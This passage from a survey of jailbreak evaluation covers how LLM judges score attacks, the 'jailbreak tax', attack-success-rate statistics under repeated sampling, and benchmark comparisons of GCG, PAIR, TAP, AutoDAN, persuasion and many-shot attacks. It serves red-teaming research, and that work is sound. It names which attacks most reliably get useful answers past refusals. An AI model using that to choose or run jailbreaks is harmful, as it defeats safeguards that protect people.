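Most of these judges did well in tests their own creators designed. In September 2026, Mu compared six judges under the same conditions. They were the HarmBench classifier, JailbreakBench's judge, StrongREJECT, JADES, JailbreakRadar, which applies three yes-or-no criteria, and *JailMeter*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, which first extracts the relevant parts of a response. All but the HarmBench classifier ran on the same language model, a version of Qwen3.8-27B modified to refuse less.

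Mu used two sets of responses that people had already labelled. The first contains 400 responses from four models under five attacks, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. The second contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks and leaves out explicit refusals, so the judges had to tell real answers from ones that only looked cooperative.

JADES matched human judgments on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and StrongREJECT on 89.5% and 93.0%. The HarmBench classifier came third on both, with 88.3% on the first. JADES also had the lowest false positive rate, counting 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set and 3.9% in the second as successes.

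The higher percentages on the second set don't mean it was easier to judge. Only 73 of its 330 responses were successes, so a judge that called every response a failure would have been right 77.9% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%. Mu's figures imply that 30 of the 85 successes it reported were actually failures, and errors like these inflate an attack's measured success rate.

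Mu suggests that JADES and StrongREJECT did well because they break the decision into smaller ones. Breaking it up can't be sufficient, because JailbreakRadar also uses separate criteria and did noticeably worse. One of its criteria is met if a response merely expresses willingness to help, which may affect its performance more than the number of steps does.

Both sets are in English. The team that proposed the JADES judge built the first, and the team that proposed the JailMeter judge built the second. A shared idea of success could have helped JADES on the first set, but JADES also did best on the second, ahead of JailMeter.

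The ranking seems to depend on which language model runs the judges, which is a bigger reason for caution. Chu and colleagues had reported 98.5% agreement for JADES on the same 400 responses, using GPT-4o. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash and kept only the 262 responses that people had labelled as clear successes or failures, which should have made the task easier. But JADES was right only 81.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for StrongREJECT, and now missed 35% of the successes.

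Some models also refuse to judge. When Chu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in most steps of JADES, the verdicts often changed because GPT-4.1 refused to process harmful text. Mu chose a modified model to avoid this problem.

The human labels have limits too. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts who labelled 700 responses agreed on 93.43% of them. A difference of a few points between two good judges may therefore depend as much on how people read borderline responses as on the judges.

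### Answers that only look right

A judge may count a fluent but false answer as a success because it lacks the knowledge to detect the error. Wu and colleagues tested this with 154 responses from models that had given a deliberately false answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successes, JADES counted 79.2%, and a model simply instructed to judge the response counted 57.8%. Nobody verified that every response was false, so some may have been real successes. Still, a judge that accepts nearly all of them is probably not checking facts.

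A second test used 137 harmless how-to guides based on wikiHow. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps so that at least one came before a step it depended on. StrongREJECT then changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had accepted, and JADES on 15.8%. The plain judge changed its verdict on 71.9%, but it also changed 26.6% of its verdicts when the new order was valid, so some of its changes came from inconsistency rather than from noticing the wrong order.

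Wu and colleagues proposed a judge called SEAV that looks up each step of a response on the web and checks whether the steps are in a sensible order. It rejected 26 of 51 responses that had counted as successes in JailbreakBench's data, but none of 77 from the set labelled by the JADES team. These disagreements don't prove that the original labels were wrong. Looking facts up helps, but it doesn't give the judge an expert's knowledge, and SEAV still accepted 42.2% of the deliberately false answers. Judging a thousand responses with it costs about $200.

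### Willingness and ability

To be useful to an attacker, a jailbreak has to get the model to answer without making the answer worse. These two goals can conflict because the attack may require the model to decode a cipher, write in a language it handles poorly or stay in character while it solves the problem.

Souly and colleagues became suspicious after trying to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The original study reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 and printed the alarming first lines of one answer. When Souly's team generated complete answers to the same request, they got general advice to plan, find materials, build and test, much like the vague reply about the paper plane.

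Souly and colleagues then ran two experiments to separate ability from willingness. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would answer the requests without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak's effect on its ability. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at getting past other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. However, PAIR and the persuasion attack still scored well as complete attacks on safety-trained models.

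Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss without a judge. They made Llama 3.1 refuse questions about mathematics or biology, through either a system prompt or fine-tuning, and then jailbroke it. Since the questions had known answers, they could simply count the correct ones. If B is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak, then

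jailbreak tax = (B − J)/B.

A fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. J excludes refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers. The success rate can vary separately.

The jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely between attacks. PAIR and similar attacks that rewrite the request reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly, but in one test on biology it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Across attacks, the success rate had no clear relation to the tax. When the researchers reversed the refusals by adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt, the model's accuracy recovered. Teaching the model to refuse had therefore not destroyed its knowledge, and the loss came from the jailbreaks.

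Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic is artificial, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested the existing safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They rewrote school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, which made the model refuse most of them. For comparison, they wrote versions about unicorns and other harmless but unusual subjects. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the bomb problems, but the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26% relative to the unicorn versions.

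The jailbreak tax was similar for larger Llama models, and Nikolić and colleagues concluded that greater capability did not reduce it. Later results from Anthropic suggest that it does. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%.

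The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models could decode some ciphers that Haiku could not. But attacks without ciphers also reduced the stronger models' accuracy only slightly. The strongest attack against Anthropic's deployed safety classifiers reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by 2%.

The loss was greater on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the one that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the loss on complicated projects. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe.

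### A breach of policy or a useful answer?

Chouldechova and colleagues regard any judge as an imperfect stand-in for the criterion researchers care about, and they criticize studies that choose a judge before defining that criterion. A developer might care whether an expert would say the response broke the company's policy, while an attacker would care whether the instructions work.

A bare breach of policy is worth counting partly because a model can otherwise look safe when it is only incompetent. Mazeika and colleagues count a model's failed attempts to comply so that they can compare safeguards across models of different ability. On most HarmBench requests, they found no relation between a model's size and its resistance to attack. The exception was requests for copyrighted text, where a response counted only if it contained the actual text. Attacks of this kind succeeded more often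 on the largest models, probably because smaller ones could not reproduce the text. If only useful content counted, a developer might not discover a weak safeguard until after releasing a model capable of producing such content.

Some requests also call for a refusal even if the model's answer would be poor. Wu and colleagues otherwise require correct content before they count a jailbreak as successful. But when a request is for, say, threats against identifiable people or instructions for making chemical weapons, they suggest counting any response other than a refusal as a failure of the model.

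The argument for requiring useful content is that the number of breaches is a poor measure of danger. Chu and colleagues argue that a model's willingness to help is worthless to an attacker without a concrete answer. If researchers count empty answers as successes, they may spend their time defending against the wrong attacks. Souly and colleagues recommend concentrating on attacks that produce good answers, such as PAIR and persuasion.

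A useful answer may still add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Souly and colleagues chose StrongREJECT questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so that other researchers could safely publish the responses. A perfect StrongREJECT score therefore doesn't show that the model made anyone more dangerous. One of the HarmBench researchers searched Google for ten minutes for each of 20 AdvBench requests and found answers to half. The researcher found no answers in equally long searches for 20 HarmBench requests that came with detailed background information. To estimate how much danger a jailbreak adds, researchers need requests whose answers are hard to find elsewhere and a judge that can recognize a correct answer.

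## What an attack success rate measures

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate (ASR) would be hard to interpret, because it also depends on which requests the researchers chose and how many responses they sampled for each.

### Requests that succeed, not attempts

Suppose a study has n requests and takes up to K responses to each. Write J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 if the judge accepts response t to request i, and 0 if not. Then

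ASR = (1/n) × the number of requests i with J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K.

If a study takes K responses to each request and counts the requests with at least one success, the result is a one-shot rate when K = 1 and an any-of-K rate when K is larger. Suppose a study takes 50 responses to each of ten requests, and six of the requests get one successful response each. The any-of-50 rate is 60%, although only 6 of the 500 responses, or 1.2%, succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name "attack success rate" misleading because the figure gives the share of goals that the attacker met, not the share of attacks that worked.

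The K responses may come from one prompt sent repeatedly, from different prompts or from different settings of the model. Some studies instead report the success rate of the best single prompt. Suppose one template works on requests 1 to 4 out of ten, and another works on requests 4 to 7. The best single template succeeds on 40% of requests, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 70%. Similarly, trying all four GCG suffixes on GPT-4 worked better than using only the best one.

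Papers have used "Top-1" for both kinds of rate, so readers have to check how each study calculated it. The choice of rate also matters to defenders. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that other versions of PAIR succeeded on requests that the best version missed. A developer who fixed only the weaknesses behind the published rate would leave those requests open to attack.

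### How small chances add up

If a try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that K independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^K, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries (the most that PAIR makes) and a 98% chance in 392. The increase comes entirely from repeating the same attack.

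This formula assumes that p stays the same and that no try affects another. PAIR breaks this assumption by design, since its attacker model learns from earlier replies. Tries can also be near-copies of each other. In one part of *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the attack produced only one prompt per request and the target model ran with almost no randomness, so a hundred tries amounted to little more than one. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to a request by the number of tries. A result near 1 means that almost every try produced a different response.

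Applying the formula to an average is also a mistake, because some requests are much easier than others. Suppose the one-shot rate on 100 requests is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance per try, about 60 will succeed at least once in 90 tries. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the one-shot rate and the any-of-90 rate are both 1%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They take n tries per request, estimate how the chances of success vary, and predict the rate for a larger number N:

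ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α.

The more requests there are with a chance of success close to zero, the smaller the constant α is and the more slowly the rate rises. For example, if half the requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the predicted rate at 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1^0.4, or about 80%. According to the paper's abstract, when the researchers used results from 100 tries to predict the rate at 1,000, they were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

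The ranking of two attacks can depend on how many tries each one gets. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text had a lower success rate with one try than prompts from a model trained to write attacks, but a higher rate with 15 tries. The better choice therefore depends on whether the attacker expects to be blocked after the first message or can keep trying.

### The estimate and what it stands for

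Chouldechova and colleagues asked when it makes sense to compare two success rates, starting with an example from medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better also covers future patients. The observed 65% is an estimate of the survival rate in the whole population, a quantity statisticians call the estimand.

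An ASR is likewise an estimate. To say what it estimates, researchers have to specify three things:

- the true criterion for success, such as an expert's verdict that a response breaks the developer's policy;
- the population of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent;
- the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access, resources and number of tries.

An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack, under specified conditions, meets the true criterion for success on a request drawn from a given population. The estimate uses a judge as a proxy for that criterion and a test set as a proxy for that population.

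Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR accurately measures its estimand. Neither condition is enough alone. A study that defined unsafe behaviour as using the word "hibiscus" could measure that behaviour perfectly, but its ASR would not measure safety.

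### 89% against 31%

Their main example of a comparison that lacks conceptual coherence comes from a 2023 paper on an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its next token. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the paper reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

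Generation Exploitation had far more chances to succeed than GCG. It sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge then checked it. GCG searched for 500 steps but took only one response, using the final suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues treat Generation Exploitation's success rate as essentially the rate at which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, because using a separate scoring model lowered the result only modestly in their tests. GCG's rate is for a single attempt. A fairer test could have taken responses to 392 of the suffixes GCG produced during its search and counted a success if any of them worked.

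To test whether the settings mattered, they repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough over 49 tries. The advantage of Generation Exploitation therefore seems to come mostly from combining varied responses with many tries. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, though, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the setting may have had some effect of its own.

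### Asking again as a baseline

If extra tries help so much, a new attack should have to beat simply repeating the request. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 attacks on eight models using 160 requests. As a baseline, each request was sent once without a jailbreak, and Llama 2 7B answered 31% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to that model 50 times each, at a very high temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% reported for the best jailbreak.

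The two figures came from different judges, so they can't establish that asking again works as well as the best attack. It is also unclear how many tries were allowed for the 88% figure. Chu and colleagues say they took the single most likely response to each candidate prompt, and mention 50 responses per request only for Generation Exploitation. Chouldechova and colleagues interpret the other rates, too, as counting a success if any of about 50 responses succeeded. They found that many papers define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

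The 83% probably overstates how often Llama 2 gave a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent plain requests to the same model 100 times each, and their language model judge gave the 50% mentioned earlier. The classifier that Chouldechova and colleagues had used as their judge gave 80%, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some of the responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Nguyen and colleagues used a more usual temperature of 0.8, and a temperature of 2.0 would presumably produce more incoherent responses.

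Even 42% is far above the 0% measured with the language model judge for a single try. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend giving the baseline as many tries as the attack. If an attack gets five responses per request, researchers should also send the plain request five times. The difference in success rates then shows what the attack's wording adds. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a harder baseline.

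Two attacks allowed the same number of responses may still need different amounts of computation. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, counted how many times each attack runs a model. GCG runs it about 256,000 times per request to test candidates, plus 500 backward runs for the gradients. PAIR sends far fewer prompts, but a model has to run once for every token it writes. With 60 replies from the target, 60 prompts from the attacker model and 500 tokens in each, that makes 60,000 runs, not counting the judge. GCG therefore needs more than a thousand times as many queries as PAIR but, by this rough measure, only about four times as much computation.

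Attackers may have different priorities. Sending thousands of cheap prompts can save money, but the company running the model may notice so many similar messages. Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers clearly separate attacks where many responses are judged from those where only one is, and compare attacks at either the same effort or the same success rate.

### How judge errors change the rate

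Measurement validity can fail even when two studies allow the same number of tries. Let a be the true one-shot rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Out of all responses, a share a are successes and a share 1 − a are failures, so the expected result is

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

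In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it reports a rate of 46% for system A and 60% for system B. The table applies the error rates implied by these figures to 1,000 responses from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
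| Accepted out of 500 real successes | 380 | 450 |
| Accepted out of 500 failures | 80 | 150 |
| Correct verdicts out of 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more successful attacks on A and counts more failed attacks on B as successes. If a paper reported only the judge's accuracy, readers would not see this difference and would wrongly conclude that B was easier to attack.

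Differences like this occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from the attack that combined a handwritten template with random search. Its success rates were 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a language model as the judge, which reversed the order. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and a version of StrongREJECT, on more than five million responses. The gap between the two judges' success rates varied by up to 24% across four models, even though all four derived from Mistral 7B. A model's writing style may be one cause. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the responses could increase a judge's miss rate on harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points.

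A judge's accuracy also depends on the mix of responses. Chu and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 94.84% of 640 responses. In the JailMeter study, Huang and colleagues tested the same judge on 330 responses without explicit refusals, a set that Mu later reused. It identified 98.63% of the successes, but only 29.09% of the responses it labelled as successes were real ones. StrongREJECT identified only 25.71% of the successes. People had labelled about 22% of the 330 responses as successes, but these figures imply that Chu and colleagues' judge would report an ASR of about 75% and StrongREJECT about 8%. Mu got much better results on this set by running StrongREJECT with a different language model, so error rates measured with one model may not hold for another.

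If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for system B, (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a human-labelled sample, then reporting the corrected figure with a confidence interval. In one of its examples, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. The measured success rate would be 30% for a model that never complied and 90% for one that always did, so differences between models would look smaller than they are.

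A simpler correction multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that are real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that this removed about 16% of the ASR reported by a classifier that accepted too many responses. The correction can't restore successes that a judge missed, and missed successes were the main problem with the language models it tested as judges.

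### False alarms over many tries

A judge's false alarms inflate any-of-K rates more than single-attempt rates, because one false alarm in K attempts is enough to count a request as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes. If its errors are independent, a model that never complied would still have an expected any-of-50 rate of 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect using human labels for 6,642 responses. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Best-of-N can draw up to 10,000 responses per request, so the judge has many chances to mistake a failure for a success.

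This correction may understate Best-of-N's success rate. Precision is measured per response, but the judge may accept several responses to the same request. If one in four accepted responses is a true success and the judge's errors are independent, a request with one accepted response has a 25% chance of being a true success, and a request with five has a 76% chance. The paper recommends collecting several accepted responses per request for this reason. The finding also doesn't undermine the original Best-of-N results, because Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged response by hand.

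The paper's title refers to its finding that the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already marked as successes. This left out the many plain refusals that would be easy to classify, and the study can't measure how many successes that judge missed.

### Which requests are in the test

A test set can also misrepresent the population it stands for. The 160 requests in the 2024 comparison included harmless questions, even though two people had reviewed each request. In some categories, such as adult content, the models answered 80% to 94% of the plain requests. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks on political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading.

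Several of the political requests only asked whether the model could do something. One asked whether it could help produce many social media posts for a campaign. Llama 3 agreed and asked for details but didn't write any posts. Another request was for campaign emails but didn't say that the campaign was political, and some of the emails Llama 3 drafted were for a company. Counting such answers as successes inflates the ASR without revealing any failure of safety training.

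Comparisons between categories are also unreliable because nobody has checked that the requests are equally hard. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult content requests were milder.

Other flawed requests can lower the rate. Souly and colleagues found one that asked "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" without listing any symptoms, and another that asked for classified information, which a model has presumably never seen. No jailbreak could get a correct answer to these, so they count as failures for every attack if the judge requires useful content.

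Duplicate requests give some goals extra weight in the success rate. The released version of AdvBench has 520 requests, and Souly and colleagues found that 24 of them ask for instructions for making a bomb. An attack that works on this one goal could raise its success rate by almost five percentage points. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) scored how similar the requests are, with 1 meaning identical. More than 45% had a near-copy at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of a sample of school mathematics problems of the same size.

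Near-duplicate requests also make a result look more certain than it is. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. That interval assumes the requests are independent draws from the population. If many are near-copies, they provide less information than 150 distinct requests would, and the true uncertainty is larger. Sampling more responses to each request doesn't solve this, because the number of distinct requests stays the same.

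### What a study needs to report

Small technical choices can change the result even with the same attack and model. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across several reasonable set-ups with a system prompt, and fell to 47% without one. For others to compare an ASR with their own, a study therefore needs to state at least the following:

- **Success:** what counts as a success, including any score threshold, and whether the percentage refers to responses or requests.
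- **Tries:** the number of prompts and responses per request, when the attack stops, and how the study chose which responses to judge.
- **Attack and target:** what the attacker can see or change, the exact model version, its system prompt, temperature and other settings, and the work done by any additional models.
- **Judge:** its version and instructions, its error rates for each attack and target model, and whether it also guided the attack.
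- **Requests:** the full list, how the researchers chose it, and which policy each request would break.
- **Baseline and uncertainty:** the results for plain requests with one try and with as many tries as the attack, and how much the results vary when the whole experiment is repeated.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend recording the result of every try and plotting success against the number of tries, so that readers can find the rate for the number that matters to them. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments partly because existing records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the published rates.

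Researchers testing the school chatbot that refuses to explain paper planes might usefully report that an attack got correct instructions for 62 of 100 listed designs within 50 responses each, and that people checked every success. The attack's wording would have added little if plain requests, also with 50 tries per design, had succeeded on 58 designs, but a lot if they had succeeded on only 5.

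Beyer and colleagues also present the case for less demanding tests. Smaller sets of requests let university researchers try ideas quickly, and they are sufficient when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests in a test, the method used for the interval above gives a range of about 93% to 100% for the true rate. Research on image generation also advanced quickly, even though its measures often did not match people's judgements.

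### When one example is enough

Many people who test AI systems don't need a rate. A developer may only want to know whether an attacker can get a certain kind of answer, and one confirmed example is enough to show that an attacker can. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exclude such "existence proof" testing from their criticism. This testing can uncover weaknesses nobody had thought to measure, and the developer can start working on a fix without knowing how often the attack succeeds.

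Comparing the safety of two models, or checking whether a fix has made attacks rarer, requires knowing how often attacks succeed, which a single example can't show. The example also has to be a real jailbreak. If a developer allows its model to help with campaign emails, the model's agreeing to do so isn't evidence about its safety training, regardless of how many tries it took.

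## Early and later attacks compared

Attacks on language models differ in what they require as well as in how often they succeed. The table compares the main families.

| Family | Access needed | Main cost | Readable text | Same text works on many requests | Works on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrases, 2019 | Weights | A gradient search | No | Yes, by design | Sometimes |
| Handwritten prompts, from 2022 | Chat window | A person's time, or almost nothing for a shared prompt | Yes | Often | Often, until developers train against them |
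| Searched suffixes, from 2023 | Weights, or output probabilities | From 20 minutes to about two hours of computing per suffix | Usually not | Sometimes | Unreliably |
| Model-written prompts, from 2023 | Chat window | Tens of queries and an attacker model | Yes | Rarely, since each prompt is for one request | Often |
| Many-shot prompts, 2024 | Chat with a long context window | Very long prompts and a supply of harmful examples | Yes | Yes | The method works on several models |
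| Multi-turn conversations, 2024 | Chat window | Up to ten turns and often an attacker model | Yes | No, the questions depend on the replies | The method works on several models |
| Repeated sampling, 2024 | Chat window | Hundreds or thousands of queries | Partly | No, but the method does | The method does, but a successful text often fails even on the same model |

Most later attacks need only chat access to the target model, but Wu and colleagues note that those written by a model often depend on a good attacker model and informative replies from the target.

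The methods are harder to rank by effort because some require work only once and others require it for every request. PAIR was far faster per request than GCG when Chao and colleagues ran both on Vicuna, but an attacker who finds a universal suffix with GCG can reuse it without searching again.

### Old and new attacks on one benchmark

In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to test 18 attacks on 33 models, with the same requests and judges throughout. The models always picked the most likely next token, so an attack couldn't succeed through lucky sampling. The table gives success rates for two open models with 7 billion parameters and for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4's weights are private, so its GCG figure comes from suffixes built using open models.

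| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.8% | 24.3% | 21.0% |
| Handwritten prompts | 0.8% | 39.0% | 11.3% |
| Trigger search (2019) | 4.5% | 19.3% | not tested |
| AutoPrompt (2020) | 15.3% | 56.3% | not tested |
| GCG (2023) | 32.5% | 65.5% | 22.0% |
| AutoDAN, starting from a handwritten prompt (2023) | 0.5% | 66.0% | not tested |
| PAIR (2023) | 9.3% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
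| TAP (2023) | 9.3% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Persuasion (2024) | 2.7% | 18.9% | 16.8% |

Among the gradient searches, the newer methods did better on both open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded about seven times as often as the trigger search. On Vicuna, the trigger search did slightly worse than plain requests. The differences nearly disappeared on Zephyr, whose developers had not trained it to refuse. Plain requests succeeded about 66% of the time on Zephyr and most attacks between 59% and 75%, so success on Zephyr is weak evidence that an attack can overcome refusals.

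On GPT-4, the GCG suffixes did barely better than plain requests, while PAIR and TAP did about twice as well. Prompts that TAP wrote for one model also worked on others. Across all the models, these transferred prompts succeeded 48.3% of the time, compared with 45.2% for prompts that TAP wrote for the model under attack.

Handwritten jailbreak prompts did worse than plain requests on GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had trained against the well-known ones. Their success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 24.5% with the June 2023 version to 2.8% with the November version, even though plain requests succeeded more often on the November version. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern with their own collection of prompts.

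GCG had the highest average success rate, at 54.3%, but this average covers only open models. The averages for PAIR and TAP include three Claude models, on which neither attack succeeded more than 10% of the time. Access to Claude came with filters the researchers couldn't switch off, so the Claude results don't measure the models' own refusals.

Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Success rates varied widely between model families but little within them. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a model's training methods and data affect its vulnerability far more than its size does.

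### Eight attacks and three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a smaller comparison that varied the judge. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3), using 50 AdvBench requests per model, or 150 cases per attack. The first judge looked only for refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and the third was a language model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric and counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

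The table combines the results for the three models and also shows how many responses each attack could draw per request.

| Attack | Responses | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting by the target model | up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception, a fixed science-fiction template | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
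| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Twenty harmful examples in the prompt | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Plain request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack came first with two of the judges and last with the third. PAIR was well ahead of GCG when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, at 91.3% against 66.0%, but slightly behind under the rubric, at 20.7% against 26.7%. The rubric gap is only nine cases out of 150, so it could easily be due to chance. The drop in PAIR's rate is much larger and may have happened because its prompts drifted from the original request, a problem TAP addresses by checking for off-topic prompts.

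No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier counted none of the DeepInception responses as successful, while the rubric counted 56. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may handle stories badly or use a different definition of success, but they had no human labels for individual responses with which to test these explanations.

Persuasion led under the rubric mainly because it succeeded on all 50 requests to Vicuna. On Llama 2 and Qwen3 together, it succeeded in 29 of 100 cases and DeepInception in 40, although DeepInception got only one response per request. There is also some reason to doubt the Vicuna result. The judge gave full marks to at least one answer for every request, even though all the responses to four requests contained a refusal phrase. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-30B, that had also written the persuasive prompts.

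Persuasion's high rank also conflicts with HarmBench, where its success rate averaged 16.6% across all the models, below the rate for plain requests. Both studies used five persuasive prompts per request. Nguyen and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of the five worked, whereas the HarmBench figures appear to be averages over the five.

Two later studies of AutoDAN agreed that it rarely worked on Llama 2. Liu and colleagues had originally reported a success rate of 60.8%, but Mazeika and colleagues got 0.5%, and Nguyen and colleagues got 4% when they looked only for refusal phrases and 0% under the rubric. All three studies found that AutoDAN worked well on Vicuna, at least when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The original result on Llama 2 may therefore have depended on details of the set-up that the later studies didn't share.

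Nguyen and colleagues reran two attacks on Vicuna to test how the number of tries affected the results. Rewriting had beaten DeepInception under the rubric by 64% to 32%, using five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When each attack was limited to five responses, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The limit also reduced the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the test can't separate the effect of fewer responses from the effect of fewer starting points.

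The three models tested, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, are all much smaller than leading commercial models, and the first two are old. Llama 2 was harder to attack than Qwen3, the newest of the three. Averaged over the eight attacks, the rubric success rate was 10% on Llama 2, 23% on Qwen3 and 47% on Vicuna. The researchers adapted the attacks to run on their computers, which affected some attacks more than others. PAIR was limited to nine responses instead of 90, and GCG ran for half the usual number of steps. The attack with twenty examples had to fit into a window of 2,048 tokens on Llama 2 and Vicuna, which left about 100 tokens per example.

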